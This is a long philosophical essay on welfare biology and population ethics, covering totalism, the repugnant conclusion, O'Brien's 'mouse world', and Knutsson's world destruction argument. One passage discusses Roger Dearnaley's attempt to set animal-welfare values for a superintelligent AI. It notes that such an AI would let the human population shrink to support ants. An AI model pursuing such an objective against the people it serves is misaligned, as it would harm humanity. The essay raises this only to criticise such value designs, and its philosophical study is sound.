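In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng modeled the balance of enjoyment and suffering in nature. He reasoned that these feelings evolved to motivate animals but that producing them uses some of an animal's resources, and he concluded that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng corrected a mistake in the model and found that either could predominate.

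A simplified version shows why. Let E be the intensity of an animal's enjoyment if it succeeds and S the intensity of its suffering if it fails. A larger gap between the two, E + S, gives it a stronger incentive. Suppose n animals fail for every one that succeeds, and a feeling of intensity x costs xᵏ, where k is greater than 1. Natural selection should favour whatever combination provides the necessary incentive at the lowest total cost, Eᵏ + nSᵏ. At that point, replacing a little enjoyment with an equal amount of suffering saves nothing, so

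Eᵏ⁻¹ = nSᵏ⁻¹.

When failure is common, suffering is an inefficient incentive because it burdens so many animals. It should therefore become milder as n rises. Whether total suffering also falls depends on k.

| k | Suffering of each animal that fails | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | E/10,000 | E/100 |
| 2 | E/100 | E |
| 3 | E/10 | 10E |

Total enjoyment is E in every row, since only one animal succeeds. Enjoyment therefore exceeds suffering in the first row, equals it in the second, and is less than it in the third. Nobody has measured k for any species. Groff and Ng's illustrations suggested that a higher rate of failure could make average welfare better or worse, and that the balance might lean towards suffering in species with more intense experiences. Groff and Ng thought the correction justified a somewhat less pessimistic view of nature.

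The model also leaves out much of what makes a life good or bad. Many young animals die as eggs or very early larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything. For those that can, a lot depends on how they die. In an invented example, a young fish spends two days at +0.01 before a predator kills it in ten minutes at −1. Adding up its welfare minute by minute gives about +19. If it instead spends the second day starving at −0.3 before the same death, the total is about −428. Finding the sign for real fish would require replacing these numbers with measurements.

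To weigh pleasure against pain, we also need a common scale. Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* describes a method that records how long animals spend at four intensities of pleasure, from satisfaction to bliss. The method defines the intensity of pain mostly by how much it disrupts what an animal is doing. But it doesn't assume that pain and pleasure share a simple scale, so even a complete record of an animal's life might not show whether the good outweighed the bad.

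This uncertainty affects recommendations about land use. The post on microorganisms guesses that soil nematodes have bad lives and speculates that soil microbes do too, but puts the probability for microbes at roughly 50% or slightly less. It therefore recommends expanding farmland, on the grounds that farmland supports fewer of these organisms than the land it replaces. If their lives are good, the same reasoning would favour letting farmland return to the wild.

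### What happened to mammals after 1850

The total mass of the world's mammals has almost tripled since the 1850s. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* that wild mammals then weighed about 200 million tonnes (fresh weight), roughly the same as people and domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) puts today's wild mammals at about 60 million tonnes.

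| Million tonnes, fresh weight | 1850s | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals | 200 | 60 |
| People and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |
| All mammals | 400 | 1,160 |

The figures for wild mammals are the least certain. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues dispute a rival method that extrapolates from local population densities. That method gives 55 million tonnes for only 158 species, which they argue implies implausibly large populations. But even if wild land mammals weighed a few tens of millions of tonnes more, the total would still have risen greatly.

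Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains that fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and cleared land made the growth in human and livestock biomass possible. Someone who judged the world only by its total mass of mammals would have to call this growth a great success.

The change since 1850 was probably an improvement for people. There are now several times as many people, and average life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to over 70. If most people's lives are worth living, human welfare has risen along with human mass.

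The effect of the loss of wild mammals on welfare is harder to judge. Most of the lost mass was marine mammals, which fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, largely because of industrial whaling. Whales are very heavy, so the lost tonnes represent relatively few animals. In a separate article, Our World in Data notes that rodents and bats make up over 90% of mammals by number, and a large fall in their numbers would hardly affect total mass. Whales also have few calves and care for them, so the worry about offspring that die young applies less to them than to most animals, and the lives lost may well have been good ones.

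Most of the added mass is livestock. Cattle alone make up 38% of all mammal biomass. Many graze outdoors for at least part of their lives, and it isn't obvious whether those lives are good or bad overall. There is stronger evidence of poor welfare in chickens, which aren't in the table because they aren't mammals. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that their legs often can't support them properly. Toby Knowles and colleagues, in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), assessed 51,000 birds from 176 commercial flocks at an average age of 40 days. Over 27% walked poorly, and 3.3% could hardly walk.

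Lame broiler chickens seem to be in pain. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (2000), T. C. Danbury and colleagues let birds choose between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamer they were, the more of the drug they took.

This doesn't prove that the average chicken's life is worse than nothing, because a bird can be in pain for part of its life and content for the rest. Researchers can compare farming systems without settling that question. *Semantic modelling of animal welfare explained* (Benthin, Kauselmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate overall welfare scores for different kinds of housing from the scientific literature. But one system can score higher than another while the animals in both have bad lives. To illustrate its method, Rethink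 Priorities assumes that hens in conventional cages are halfway from neutral to their worst state, and that cage-free hens are a quarter of the way. With a range of one third, the total welfare of a tonne of two-kilogram hens would be −83 in cages and −42 outside them. On these assumptions, moving the hens out of cages would halve the harm without changing the biomass.

Measuring life by mass also directs attention to the wrong animals. A TABLE article on animal ethics and food reports that the food system contains hundreds of billions of live animals at any moment. Most of them are small. Farms held about 230 billion shrimp in 2020, and Rethink Priorities' *Welfare considerations for farmed shrimp* reports that a large percentage die before reaching slaughter age.

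We can very roughly add up the welfare of people, poultry and farmed shrimp, using invented averages of +0.5 for people and −0.2 for the animals. The world's people weigh about 400 million tonnes and contribute +10 per tonne, or +4 billion. Its poultry weigh about 33 million tonnes and contribute −33 per tonne, or −1.1 billion. With Rethink Priorities' earlier median welfare range of 0.031 for shrimp, the shrimp contribute −1.4 billion and the total is +1.5 billion. With the book's figure of 0.27, they contribute −12.4 billion and the total is −9.5 billion. Both sums assume the same animals with lives that go equally well, so the total changes from positive to negative only because of the revised estimate of how intensely shrimp can feel.

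## Does maximising total welfare also replace people?

If we knew exactly how much welfare each shrimp, chicken and human life contained, someone who had given up biomass as a target might try to maximise total welfare instead. Totalism, the view that one population is better than another if and only if its total welfare is higher, supports this choice.

Total welfare is a much better measure than biomass for comparing people with bacteria, since bacteria that feel nothing would add no welfare. But total welfare is still a sum, and an agent maximising it would spend limited resources on whatever adds the most welfare per unit of resource. The agent would choose to keep people only if they turned food and space into welfare more efficiently than any other animal.

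### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that totalism has a troubling implication even if we consider only people. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) illustrates it with numbers. Suppose a million people have a million units of pleasure each. Many of us would prefer a population of two million with 999,999 units each, since everyone is almost as happy and there is nearly twice as much pleasure. By the same reasoning, four million people with 999,998 units each would be better still. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each life, we end with a vast number of people who have one unit each. Every step except the last raises the total, and the last leaves it unchanged, so totalism ranks this final population above the original million.

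We don't need all those doublings to outweigh the original population. The first million people have a trillion units between them, so slightly more than a trillion people with one unit each would have a larger total.

Totalism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population would be better even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He imagined such people living on "muzak and potatoes", with few pains and none of the best things in life.

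He also reached much the same conclusion through another argument, known as the mere addition paradox. Suppose a million people each have 100 units of welfare, and we add a million others with 50 units each. The newcomers harm nobody and are glad to be alive, so it is hard to see how they make things worse. If everyone had 80 units instead, the total would rise from 150 million to 160 million and the inequality would disappear, which seems to be an improvement. So a population of two million people with 80 units each seems better than one million with 100 each. If we repeat the two steps often enough, we reach a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, and by the same reasoning it seems better than the original million.

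Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, believe the repugnant conclusion is true. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion*, Tännsjö complains about the "slander" it has received. In 2021 he joined Sebo and many other researchers in arguing that a theory of population ethics can be acceptable even if it implies the conclusion.

### From people to ants

The reasoning doesn't require the larger population to be human. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, starts with a million happy people and replaces them with two million chimpanzees, each more than half as happy. Four million dogs, each more than half as happy as a chimpanzee, would be better still. The series could end with oysters that can barely feel anything. If each oyster had a millionth of a person's happiness, slightly more than a trillion oysters would outweigh the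 original million people.

Sebo uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the animal version, which says that if we had to choose between creating people and creating ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, then other things being equal we should create the ants. If a happy ant had a millionth of a happy person's welfare at any moment, 8 quadrillion happy ants would have as much welfare as humanity. That is less than half the number of ants now alive, and they would weigh about a tenth as much as humanity does.

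In *New article on the Repugnant Conclusion of Effective Animal Altruism*, Vera Flocke applies the mere addition paradox to animal advocacy. She argues that if we should always do whatever maximises animals' total welfare, then we ought to build more confined feeding operations. The argument presumably assumes that the additional animals' lives would be at least slightly worth living, which is doubtful for many farmed animals today. But the conclusion would still be uncomfortable for farms where animals' lives were only just worth living.

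Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the rebugnant conclusion in theory. They could avoid it by rejecting hedonism, totalism or the duty to maximise, but he thinks that would be worse. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that we should expect this conclusion to seem implausible even if it is true, because we are self-interested, biased towards our own species and bad at imagining large numbers.

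This is a good reason to distrust our reaction, but not to believe the conclusion, since the same biases would also make a false claim about ants seem absurd. The case for totalism also relies on intuitions, such as the judgement that two million very happy people are better than one million.

In practice, he thinks utilitarians can mostly avoid creating insects for now. We don't know how to give insects good lives, especially when most of their young die early. We might also do more good in the long run by ensuring that humanity survives, since people could later create far more happy beings than exist today. But he expects the best future population to be either far more beings that are much smaller or far fewer that are much larger, some of which might be AI systems.

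These practical reasons protect people only as a means to more pleasure. An agent who wants the most pleasure will look after people only for as long as the ants need them. Sebo acknowledges that his appeal to the far future replaces a surprising conclusion about the present with one about the future.

He also gives the example of climate change. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so climate change might produce a world with more animals and more total welfare but less welfare on average. If the smaller animals' lives were good and they had more expected welfare than people and other large animals, a utilitarian would have to judge the near-term effects of climate change mainly by how they affected those smaller animals. He stresses that this is only a possibility, and adds that climate change could still be bad overall because it makes humanity less likely to survive to spread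 happiness later.

### Tiny chances and huge numbers

Totalists also have to decide what to do about organisms that probably feel nothing. Sebo compares this problem to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger asks for $10 today and promises to return $20 tomorrow. You refuse because you think he probably won't pay. He then keeps raising the offer. If he promises $10 trillion and you think there is a one in 100 billion chance he will pay, the expected return on your $10 is $100. Under standard decision theory, you should hand over the money.

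The animal version is "Pascal's bugging". Suppose bacteria have a one in a billion chance of being sentient and, if they are, each has a billionth of a person's welfare. The Earth's 10³⁰ or so bacteria would then have as much expected welfare as a trillion people, about 125 times as much as humanity. Sebo thinks it would be rash to put the chance at zero, because we can't directly observe any mind but our own. He accepts Pascal's bugging in theory too, though he notes that we may know too little about what is good for microbes to act on it.

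One way to resist is to ignore extremely small probabilities, but this can go badly wrong. If a pollutant gives each of 8 billion people a one in two billion chance of dying, it will kill four people on average, and we shouldn't ignore it just because each person's risk is tiny. With so many separate risks, the pollutant will almost certainly kill someone. But bacteria are so alike that probably either vast numbers of them feel something or none do, so having more bacteria hardly changes the chance that any do. It seems reasonable to me to disregard a remote possibility of that kind while still taking the pollutant seriously, though it means giving up the standard rule for calculating expected value.

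Rejecting very small probabilities wouldn't be enough to protect people, though. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, discusses an invention from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*. Yayflies are gnats that a character has redesigned to spend their few hours of adult life in intense joy. Schwitzgebel assumes that 100 million of them, which would weigh as much as a 100-kilogram person, could hatch each day using the resources that keep one person alive for a day. He gives them a 0.1% chance of being sentient and, if they are, a millionth of a person's lifetime pleasure each. Over a human lifetime of 100,000 days, the expected pleasure is

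0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

times that of the person. Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, but his figures multiply to ten thousand. Either way, a utilitarian who had to choose should fund the flies, and a chance of one in a thousand is far too high to dismiss. He invites anyone who dislikes this result to consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

### How much welfare does a meal buy?

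O'Brien makes the comparison with an animal that almost everyone agrees is sentient. He imagines a "population engineer" who wants as much welfare as possible from limited resources and doesn't mind which species has it. She needs to know how much welfare each species yields per unit of resources, which he calls its efficiency of welfare production. This is the ratio v/c from the example of trees, deer and beetles, with welfare in place of mass.

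O'Brien illustrates this with mice. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so a person's food would feed 600 mice. O'Brien finds it implausible that a person enjoys a meal more than 100 times as much as a mouse does. Even if a person enjoys it exactly 100 times as much, the 600 mice together would get six times as much pleasure from the food as the person.

O'Brien then extends the argument from meals to whole lives. Rethink Priorities didn't estimate a welfare range for mice, so he assumes a quarter of the human range, because mice are social and playful and are more closely related to us than pigs or chickens are. At that range, the 600 mice could have 150 times as much welfare at any moment as the person whose food they eat.

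He allows that if we were confident that insects or oysters could have good lives, one of them might be even more efficient than mice.

### Testing the mouse calculation

The figure of 600 probably overstates the mice's advantage, because laboratory mice eat dry pellets, while much of a person's 1.8 kilograms of food is water. Three grams of pellets contain about 10 kilocalories, and a person needs roughly 2,000 a day, so the energy in a person's food would feed about 200 mice. In the example of the meal, the mice's advantage falls from six to two.

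The welfare range matters even more. A mouse has about 71 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Budolfson and Spears's formula raises the ratio of these counts to a power, and the result depends heavily on which power is used. The table shows the mice's total welfare if the person's is 1, assuming the mice live as close to the top of their range as the person does.

| Source of the mouse's range | Range | 600 mice | 200 mice |
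|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien's assumption | 0.25 | 150 | 50 |
| Neurons, exponent 0.5 | 0.029 | 17 | 6 |
| Neurons, exponent 1 | 0.00083 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

People come out ahead only in the last row, where welfare is proportional to the number of neurons. We can't dismiss that assumption, though there isn't much evidence for it.

Food is also only part of the cost of keeping anyone alive and happy. Mice need warmth, space and clean bedding, and people need houses, schools and hospitals. Mice are more efficient if a mouse's full cost, as a fraction of a person's, is lower than its welfare range. Suppose a good life costs $12,000 a year for a person and 20 cents a day, or $73 a year, for a mouse. With a welfare range of 0.25, mice are the better investment if each costs less than $3,000 a year. With a range of 0.029 the limit is about $350, so mice are still the better investment. With a range of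 0.00083 the limit is about $10, so people are the better investment.

The mice also need keepers. If one person can look after a thousand mice, each mouse's cost rises by a thousandth of a person's upkeep, or $12 a year. This hardly matters if the range is 0.25, but it rules out mice in the least favourable case. Keepers need farmers, builders and doctors too, so the "minimum" human population might be large, though the keepers' own welfare also counts. O'Brien suggests that AI systems might eventually do the work, in which case the engineer may not need people at all. He adds that if digital minds can be sentient, simple digital animals would probably be cheaper to run than digital people, so the same problem would return.

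Finally, the mice have to be happy. Crowded mice might be stressed or aggressive, and a large population of miserable mice would be worse than none. O'Brien recognises this and says the engineer could choose another species that thrives in crowds. His argument therefore requires only that some small animal, not necessarily a mouse, needs few resources to live well relative to the welfare in its life. On most estimates that seems likely.

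### Mouse world and human world

If the engineer succeeds, she creates what O'Brien calls "mouse world", which contains a huge number of happy domesticated mice and as few other animals as possible. Each life contains little welfare. A mouse with a quarter of a human's welfare range that lives two years instead of 80 has at most 1/160 of a person's lifetime welfare. Nobody writes music or studies philosophy, except perhaps some of the mice's keepers. Most other species have disappeared because they used resources that could have supported more mice. Wild animals are a particularly poor use of land from the engineer's point of view, since many may have bad lives and the rest produce welfare inefficiently.

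We could try to avoid replacing people with mice by giving more weight to what is distinctive about human lives. Suppose that friendship, great music and intellectual work contribute so much welfare that no feasible number of mice could match them. The engineer would then want as many people as possible to enjoy these things. She would end animal farming, because crops feed more people when people eat them directly, and "pave over" wilderness to make room. O'Brien finds this "human world" appealing in some ways, since everyone in it has an excellent life, but it contains hardly more wild animals or variety than mouse world.

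Both worlds lose their wild animals for the same reason the deer disappeared in the forest example. As with biomass, real limits would preserve some variety, but the engineer would keep elephants only if they were useful or if some land could support nothing better.

A person who values total welfare might find a world filled with people acceptable. O'Brien allows for this, and says that committed totalists can read his paper as an account of what their view implies. Those implications depend heavily on the theory of welfare. If simple hedonism is true, totalists should probably prefer small animals, but if human pleasures such as listening to Mozart count for enough, they should fill the world with people. A modest change in the value of those pleasures could therefore reverse the recommendation.

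### Why the usual practical escapes fail

Philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion often say that we'll never have to act on it. O'Brien attributes one version of this reply to Michael Huemer, who argues that a larger human population wouldn't necessarily raise total welfare. If doubling the number of people more than halved their average welfare, the total would fall. But more people might produce more inventions and art, which would make everyone better off. So the best human population may be one in which people live rather well.

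Tännsjö notes that the repugnant conclusion concerns imaginary populations. If ten billion people have excellent lives, a population with a hundredth as much welfare per person would need more than a trillion people to have more total welfare, and the Earth may be unable to support that many. O'Brien adds that governments would need extreme control over reproduction to create such a population. Such control would probably fail, and many of us think it would be wrong even if it worked.

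He argues that these replies are much weaker for animals. Mice are cheaper to feed than people, and switching from people to mice would lower average welfare, so the conflict between the average and the total is real. Very large animal populations are also possible, since farms already raised between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans in 2017. And farmers routinely control animals' breeding. Mice may have some interest in making their own choices, but controlling their reproduction doesn't seem nearly as bad as controlling ours. In response to Sebo's worry about animals whose young mostly die, he says that keepers could limit breeding and feed every animal that was born.

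O'Brien concedes that mouse world would require worldwide agreement, which most people would never give. But a totalist could start on a smaller scale, with colonies of happy mice. He thinks these would be so cheap that utilitarians ought to take them seriously as a way of improving the world, but he finds it implausible that anyone has a reason to create them.

A totalist could reply that there are better ways to spend the money. On the figures used earlier for laying hens, moving a hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free barn raises her welfare by about 0.08 units, where 1 is the welfare of a person at the top of the human range. A mouse halfway between neutral and its best possible state would add about 0.125. So moving hens is the better use of the money as long as it costs less than two thirds as much per animal each year as keeping a mouse, which seems likely. This is a fair answer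 to someone deciding where to donate now, but it only postpones the difficulty, because totalism would still favour spending the money on mice once all the hens had good lives.

### Goods that outrank any number of lesser ones

Some philosophers avoid these results by giving up totalism, for example by ranking populations by average welfare. Others deny that all welfare lies on a single scale, where enough of one kind can outweigh any other. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. If the pleasure of poetry is higher in this sense than a mouse's pleasure in food, no number of well-fed mice can make up for the loss of poetry.

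The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart took the opposite side in the 1920s. He accepted that a long enough oyster-like life with slightly more pleasure than pain would be worth more than the best human life, although he expected some moralists to find this repugnant. O'Brien lists him with Bentham and Sidgwick among those who see no sharp break between the welfare of people and that of simpler animals.

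Critics ask hedonists to choose between a human life and an oyster's. In Roger Crisp's well-known version, an angel offers a soul waiting to be born either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn died at 77 after a successful and enjoyable career. The oyster feels only mild pleasure, like floating drunk in a warm bath, but can live as long as the soul likes. Some people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived. If they are right, the best things in a human life are lexically superior to the oyster's pleasure, which means that some amount of those things is better than any amount of that pleasure.

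This view has a well-known problem. Imagine a thousand kinds of life between Haydn's and the oyster's, each slightly less good than the one before. It seems that enough lives of the second kind would be better than one life like Haydn's, since they are almost as good and there are more of them. Enough lives of the third kind would then be better than those, and so on. Suppose "better than" is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Then some number of oyster lives must be better than Haydn's. Someone who accepts transitivity but rejects this conclusion must hold that, at some point in the series, no number of slightly worse lives could make up for the better ones. It is hard to believe that losing one good melody or one friend could make such a difference.

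The argument does need each step to lower welfare by enough. A series of lives with 100, 75, 62.5 and 56.25 units of welfare could continue for ever, with each drop half the size of the last, and never fall below 50. But we can remove the good features of Haydn's life a few at a time until only an oyster's mild pleasure is left, and this takes a finite number of steps. The possibility of ever smaller steps is therefore not much of an objection.

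In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) tried to answer the problem by combining "a strong form of lexical superiority" with imprecision. Two things are imprecisely comparable if neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. For example, we might rank neither of two great artists, a novelist and a composer, above the other, and not change our minds if the composer had written one more good quartet. If two neighbouring populations in the series are imprecisely comparable, the larger one is neither better nor worse. This breaks the chain of comparisons, so we can deny that the oysters are better than Haydn without giving up transitivity or claiming that one melody makes an enormous difference.

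Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit's view still has objectionable implications. It is also unclear what an agent should do at the imprecise steps. If each population is no worse than the one before it, an agent who makes each choice separately could move all the way from Haydn to the oysters. To prevent this, the agent would have to remember the beginning of the series and refuse to end up with anything worse than the population it started with.

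Lexical superiority would also strengthen the case for human world. If no amount of a deer's pleasure can make up for the loss of the best human goods, the engineer has a reason to replace every forest with housing for people who enjoy those goods, at least until adding people no longer produces more of them. And if Haydn's life ranks above the oyster's, some other being's life might rank above Haydn's. Anyone who appeals to higher goods to argue against replacing people needs to explain why the highest goods are human ones.

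### Weights that stop the ants from winning

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, ran into the same problem when he tried to design values for a superintelligent AI that would give moral weight to every animal with a nervous system. With 20 quadrillion ants and 8 billion people, equal weights would let the ants' interests outweigh ours by about 2.5 million to one. An ant also needs roughly a ten-millionth of the resources a person does. The AI would therefore do best by letting the human population shrink and supporting more ants. If it found an even smaller animal with a nervous system, it would favour that animal over ants for the same reason.

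An obvious remedy is to give more weight to animals with more complex brains. Dearnaley considered using the logarithm of the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, because the abilities of artificial neural networks tend to rise with the logarithm of their size. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and an ant about 10⁸, so each person would count for 14 and each ant for 8. The ants would still outweigh us by more than a million to one, because a person needs ten million times the resources of an ant but would count for less than twice as much.

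We can work out which weights would solve the problem. Let wᵢ be the weight of one animal of species *i*, cᵢ the resources it needs and nᵢ the number of them, and suppose that every animal is equally happy by the standards of its species. The AI maximises w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … with a fixed supply of resources, R. It will favour one species over the rest unless every species has the same ratio of weight to resources, which means that wᵢ = k × cᵢ for some constant k. The total is then

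k × (c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …) = kR,

whichever animals the AI chooses.

Dearnaley reached this answer and proposed that an animal's moral weight should rise in proportion to its resource needs, or roughly to its body weight. He admits this is a fudge to get the result he wants, with no independent moral justification.

This stops the AI from favouring ants but doesn't make it favour people. A person needs about as much as ten million ants do, and so counts for as much as they do. Replacing 8 billion contented people with 80 quadrillion contented ants, the same swap that counted against biomass, would therefore leave total welfare unchanged.

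If each animal's happiness is multiplied by its body weight, biomass is part of the target again. At a given level of happiness, twice the mass of animals is twice as good. Large animals also need less food per kilogram. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another typically needs only about 1,000 times as much food. If food were the only limit, the AI would therefore favour the largest animals it could keep happy.

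Weighting individuals by the resources they need also has strange effects. If engineers found a way for people to live equally well on half the food and energy, each person would count for half as much. An animal that wastes food would matter more than an efficient one with the same feelings.

Dearnaley also considered giving each species a fixed weight to share among its members. A hundred people would then have as much weight as ten billion, so the AI would have a reason to reduce the population whenever that made the remaining people slightly happier. He could fix this with further adjustments, but their only purpose would be to produce the right answer. He concluded that nobody should try to give a first superintelligence such values. For now, he would let animals count only because people care about them. That protects people, but it also means an animal's pain would no longer matter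 if everybody stopped caring about it, which is hard to accept if sentience is what makes a being a moral patient.

### Killing everyone to make room

So far the engineer could have reached her goal slowly, by letting people have fewer children. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) asks what utilitarians should say if a quicker method were available. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that our only aim should be to minimise suffering, often object that it seems to require painlessly killing everyone, since nobody suffers in an empty world. Knutsson argues that ordinary utilitarianism faces an objection at least as strong.

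In Simon Knutsson's "Suboptimal Earth" case, someone can kill every person or every sentient being on Earth and replace them with others, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the victims live in a world without suffering. If the replacements would have even slightly more total welfare, utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. Dale Jamieson described a similar argument in 1984, using replacements who are just as happy as the people they replace.

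Replacing people might even increase suffering. Suppose the present population has 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while its replacements would have 200 units of happiness and 90 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 90 to 110, so a utilitarian should replace everyone even though there would be nine times as much suffering. Knutsson thinks killing is easier to excuse when it prevents something terrible, as when we put down an animal in agony, than when it makes room for happier beings.

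Some utilitarians reply that being replaced wouldn't be so bad. Knutsson quotes Tännsjö's suggestion that we should willingly step aside for wiser and happier successors, though Tännsjö may have had a gradual and peaceful change in mind. Others reply that killing everyone would almost never be the best option in real life, or that people who try to calculate when killing is justified will do more harm than those who firmly rule it out. These are good reasons to distrust anyone who proposes such a plan, but they don't change what the theory implies about the imagined case, where we stipulate that the plan works.

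Adding a rule against killing to totalism would block Knutsson's cases, and many of us believe in such a rule anyway. But it wouldn't stop us from being replaced. If everyone chose not to have children and left the planet to a trillion happy mice, no one would break the rule, and a totalist could still have to call the result an improvement.

### Should people come first?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, combine two claims that many people find reasonable: we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and many insects have at least a millionth of an average person's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would matter as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive. A colony of ten million ants would matter as much as ten people, so if a runaway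 trolley were about to destroy the colony and we could divert the trolley only by killing a neighbour, we should apparently do so.

Giving up welfare as the measure might not restore our priority. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue from two premises: beings who can deliberate at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and AI systems will soon consciously deliberate that well. Someone who thinks people outrank ants because of our intelligence may then have to accept that more intelligent machines outrank us. They find it suspiciously self-serving to set a threshold that puts us above every other animal and then deny that there could be a higher one.

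Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also criticise Sebo for leading readers towards radical conclusions about insects and then giving mild advice. They ask why we should assume that we may go on meeting our own needs if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours. They wonder whether his principles would allow a future in which a few people in protective suits tend an ecosystem of happy microbes.

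The two philosophers agree that certain common principles would deprive humanity of its priority. One is tempted to accept that we don't deserve the priority we usually receive, while the other would sooner reject or qualify the principles. I lean towards rejecting totalism, because its supporters rely on judgements about cases, and few of those are firmer than the belief that a world of mice would be a poor substitute for a flourishing humanity.

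Bias towards our own species could explain some of that confidence, as the experiments with boats and clever monkeys suggest. But everyone in the original repugnant conclusion is human, so people who prefer ten billion excellent lives to a much larger number of lives barely worth living can't be favouring their own species, although they may be failing to imagine how large a number like a trillion is.

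## Does it matter how welfare is spread, and not only how much there is?

An agent who maximises total welfare doesn't care who has it. Such an agent would be indifferent between ten people with 80 units each and 1,600 mice with half a unit each, because both groups have a total of 800. Many critics of totalism think that a world's value also depends on how welfare is spread among individuals. Although each person's life contains much more welfare than a mouse's, only some of these distributive views rank people above mice. Others strengthen the case for the mice, and some imply that it would be better to replace people with other animals or with nobody at all.

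### Individuals as containers

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense to accept pain at the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls thought utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's gains and losses happened to one person. Nozick made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If we harm one person to bring larger gains to others, we have used that person and benefited the others, and there is no larger being for whom the harm was worthwhile.

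Regan made the objection on behalf of animals. He said utilitarians see individuals as cups of sweet or bitter liquid, much like Singer's receptacles, but he thought the cups matter as well as the liquid. He argued that every "subject of a life", meaning roughly a being with desires, memories and a welfare of its own, has equal inherent value, however pleasant or unpleasant its life is. On this view, a farmer can't make up for killing a hen by hatching another.

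This objection is strong against killing everyone to make room for happier successors, as in Knutsson's cases, but much weaker against a peaceful replacement. If people chose to have no more children and left the planet to mice, nobody would have sacrificed anyone, and people who never exist can't complain that we treated them as containers. We also can't tell from Regan's claim of equal inherent value how many beings there should be, or of what kind. To compare the resulting worlds, we need a way of ranking populations.

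### The average

Suppose one world contains only ten people, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, a second contains only a million mice, each with 0.5, and a third contains both groups. O'Brien's assumptions imply this ratio of human to mouse welfare for a mouse that lives two years. The table shows four ways of scoring these worlds.

| | People only | Mice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 800 | 500,000 | 500,800 |
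| Average welfare | 80 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Total after subtracting 5 from each life | 750 | −4,500,000 | −4,499,250 |
| Total of the square roots | 89 | 707,107 | 707,196 |

On the average view, one population is better than another if its average welfare is higher. This view ranks the world of people first by a wide margin, but it also implies that we could greatly improve the third of these worlds by removing a million happy mice. The average would rise from 0.5 to 80, though nobody who remained would be better off.

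The view doesn't reliably protect people either. A single being with a welfare of 81 has a higher average than 8 billion people with 80 each. That being needn't have a richer mind than ours, because it could have a longer life instead. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, notes that Greenland sharks live for an estimated three to five hundred years. If a shark lived for 400 years and had a quarter of a person's welfare at each moment, its lifetime welfare would be 100, compared with the person's 80. On this view, a population of only these sharks would be better than any mixture of sharks and people.

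The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on who else exists. A child with a lifetime welfare of 40 would lower the average in the world of ten people from 80 to about 76, but would raise it slightly if the million mice existed too. So whether a couple should have the child could depend on how many mice live on a distant island. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, recalls Parfit's version of this objection, that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

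The average view also has worse implications. Adding one tormented person at −100 to the ten people would bring the average down to 64, while adding ten people at 40, whose lives are well worth living, would bring it down to 60. The view therefore favours adding the tormented person. We could avoid the difficulty about mice by averaging only people's welfare, but then a million mice in agony would make no difference to how good the world is.

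### Critical levels

Another proposal is to count a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, explain that a life exactly at the level makes the world neither better nor worse, and a life below it makes the world worse even if it is worth living for the one who lives it. If uᵢ is the welfare of individual *i* and c is the critical level, the value of a population is

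(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + (u₃ − c) + …

With a level of 5, each person in the example adds 75 and each happy mouse subtracts 4.5. Under this method, unlike under averaging, the value of adding a mouse doesn't depend on who else exists.

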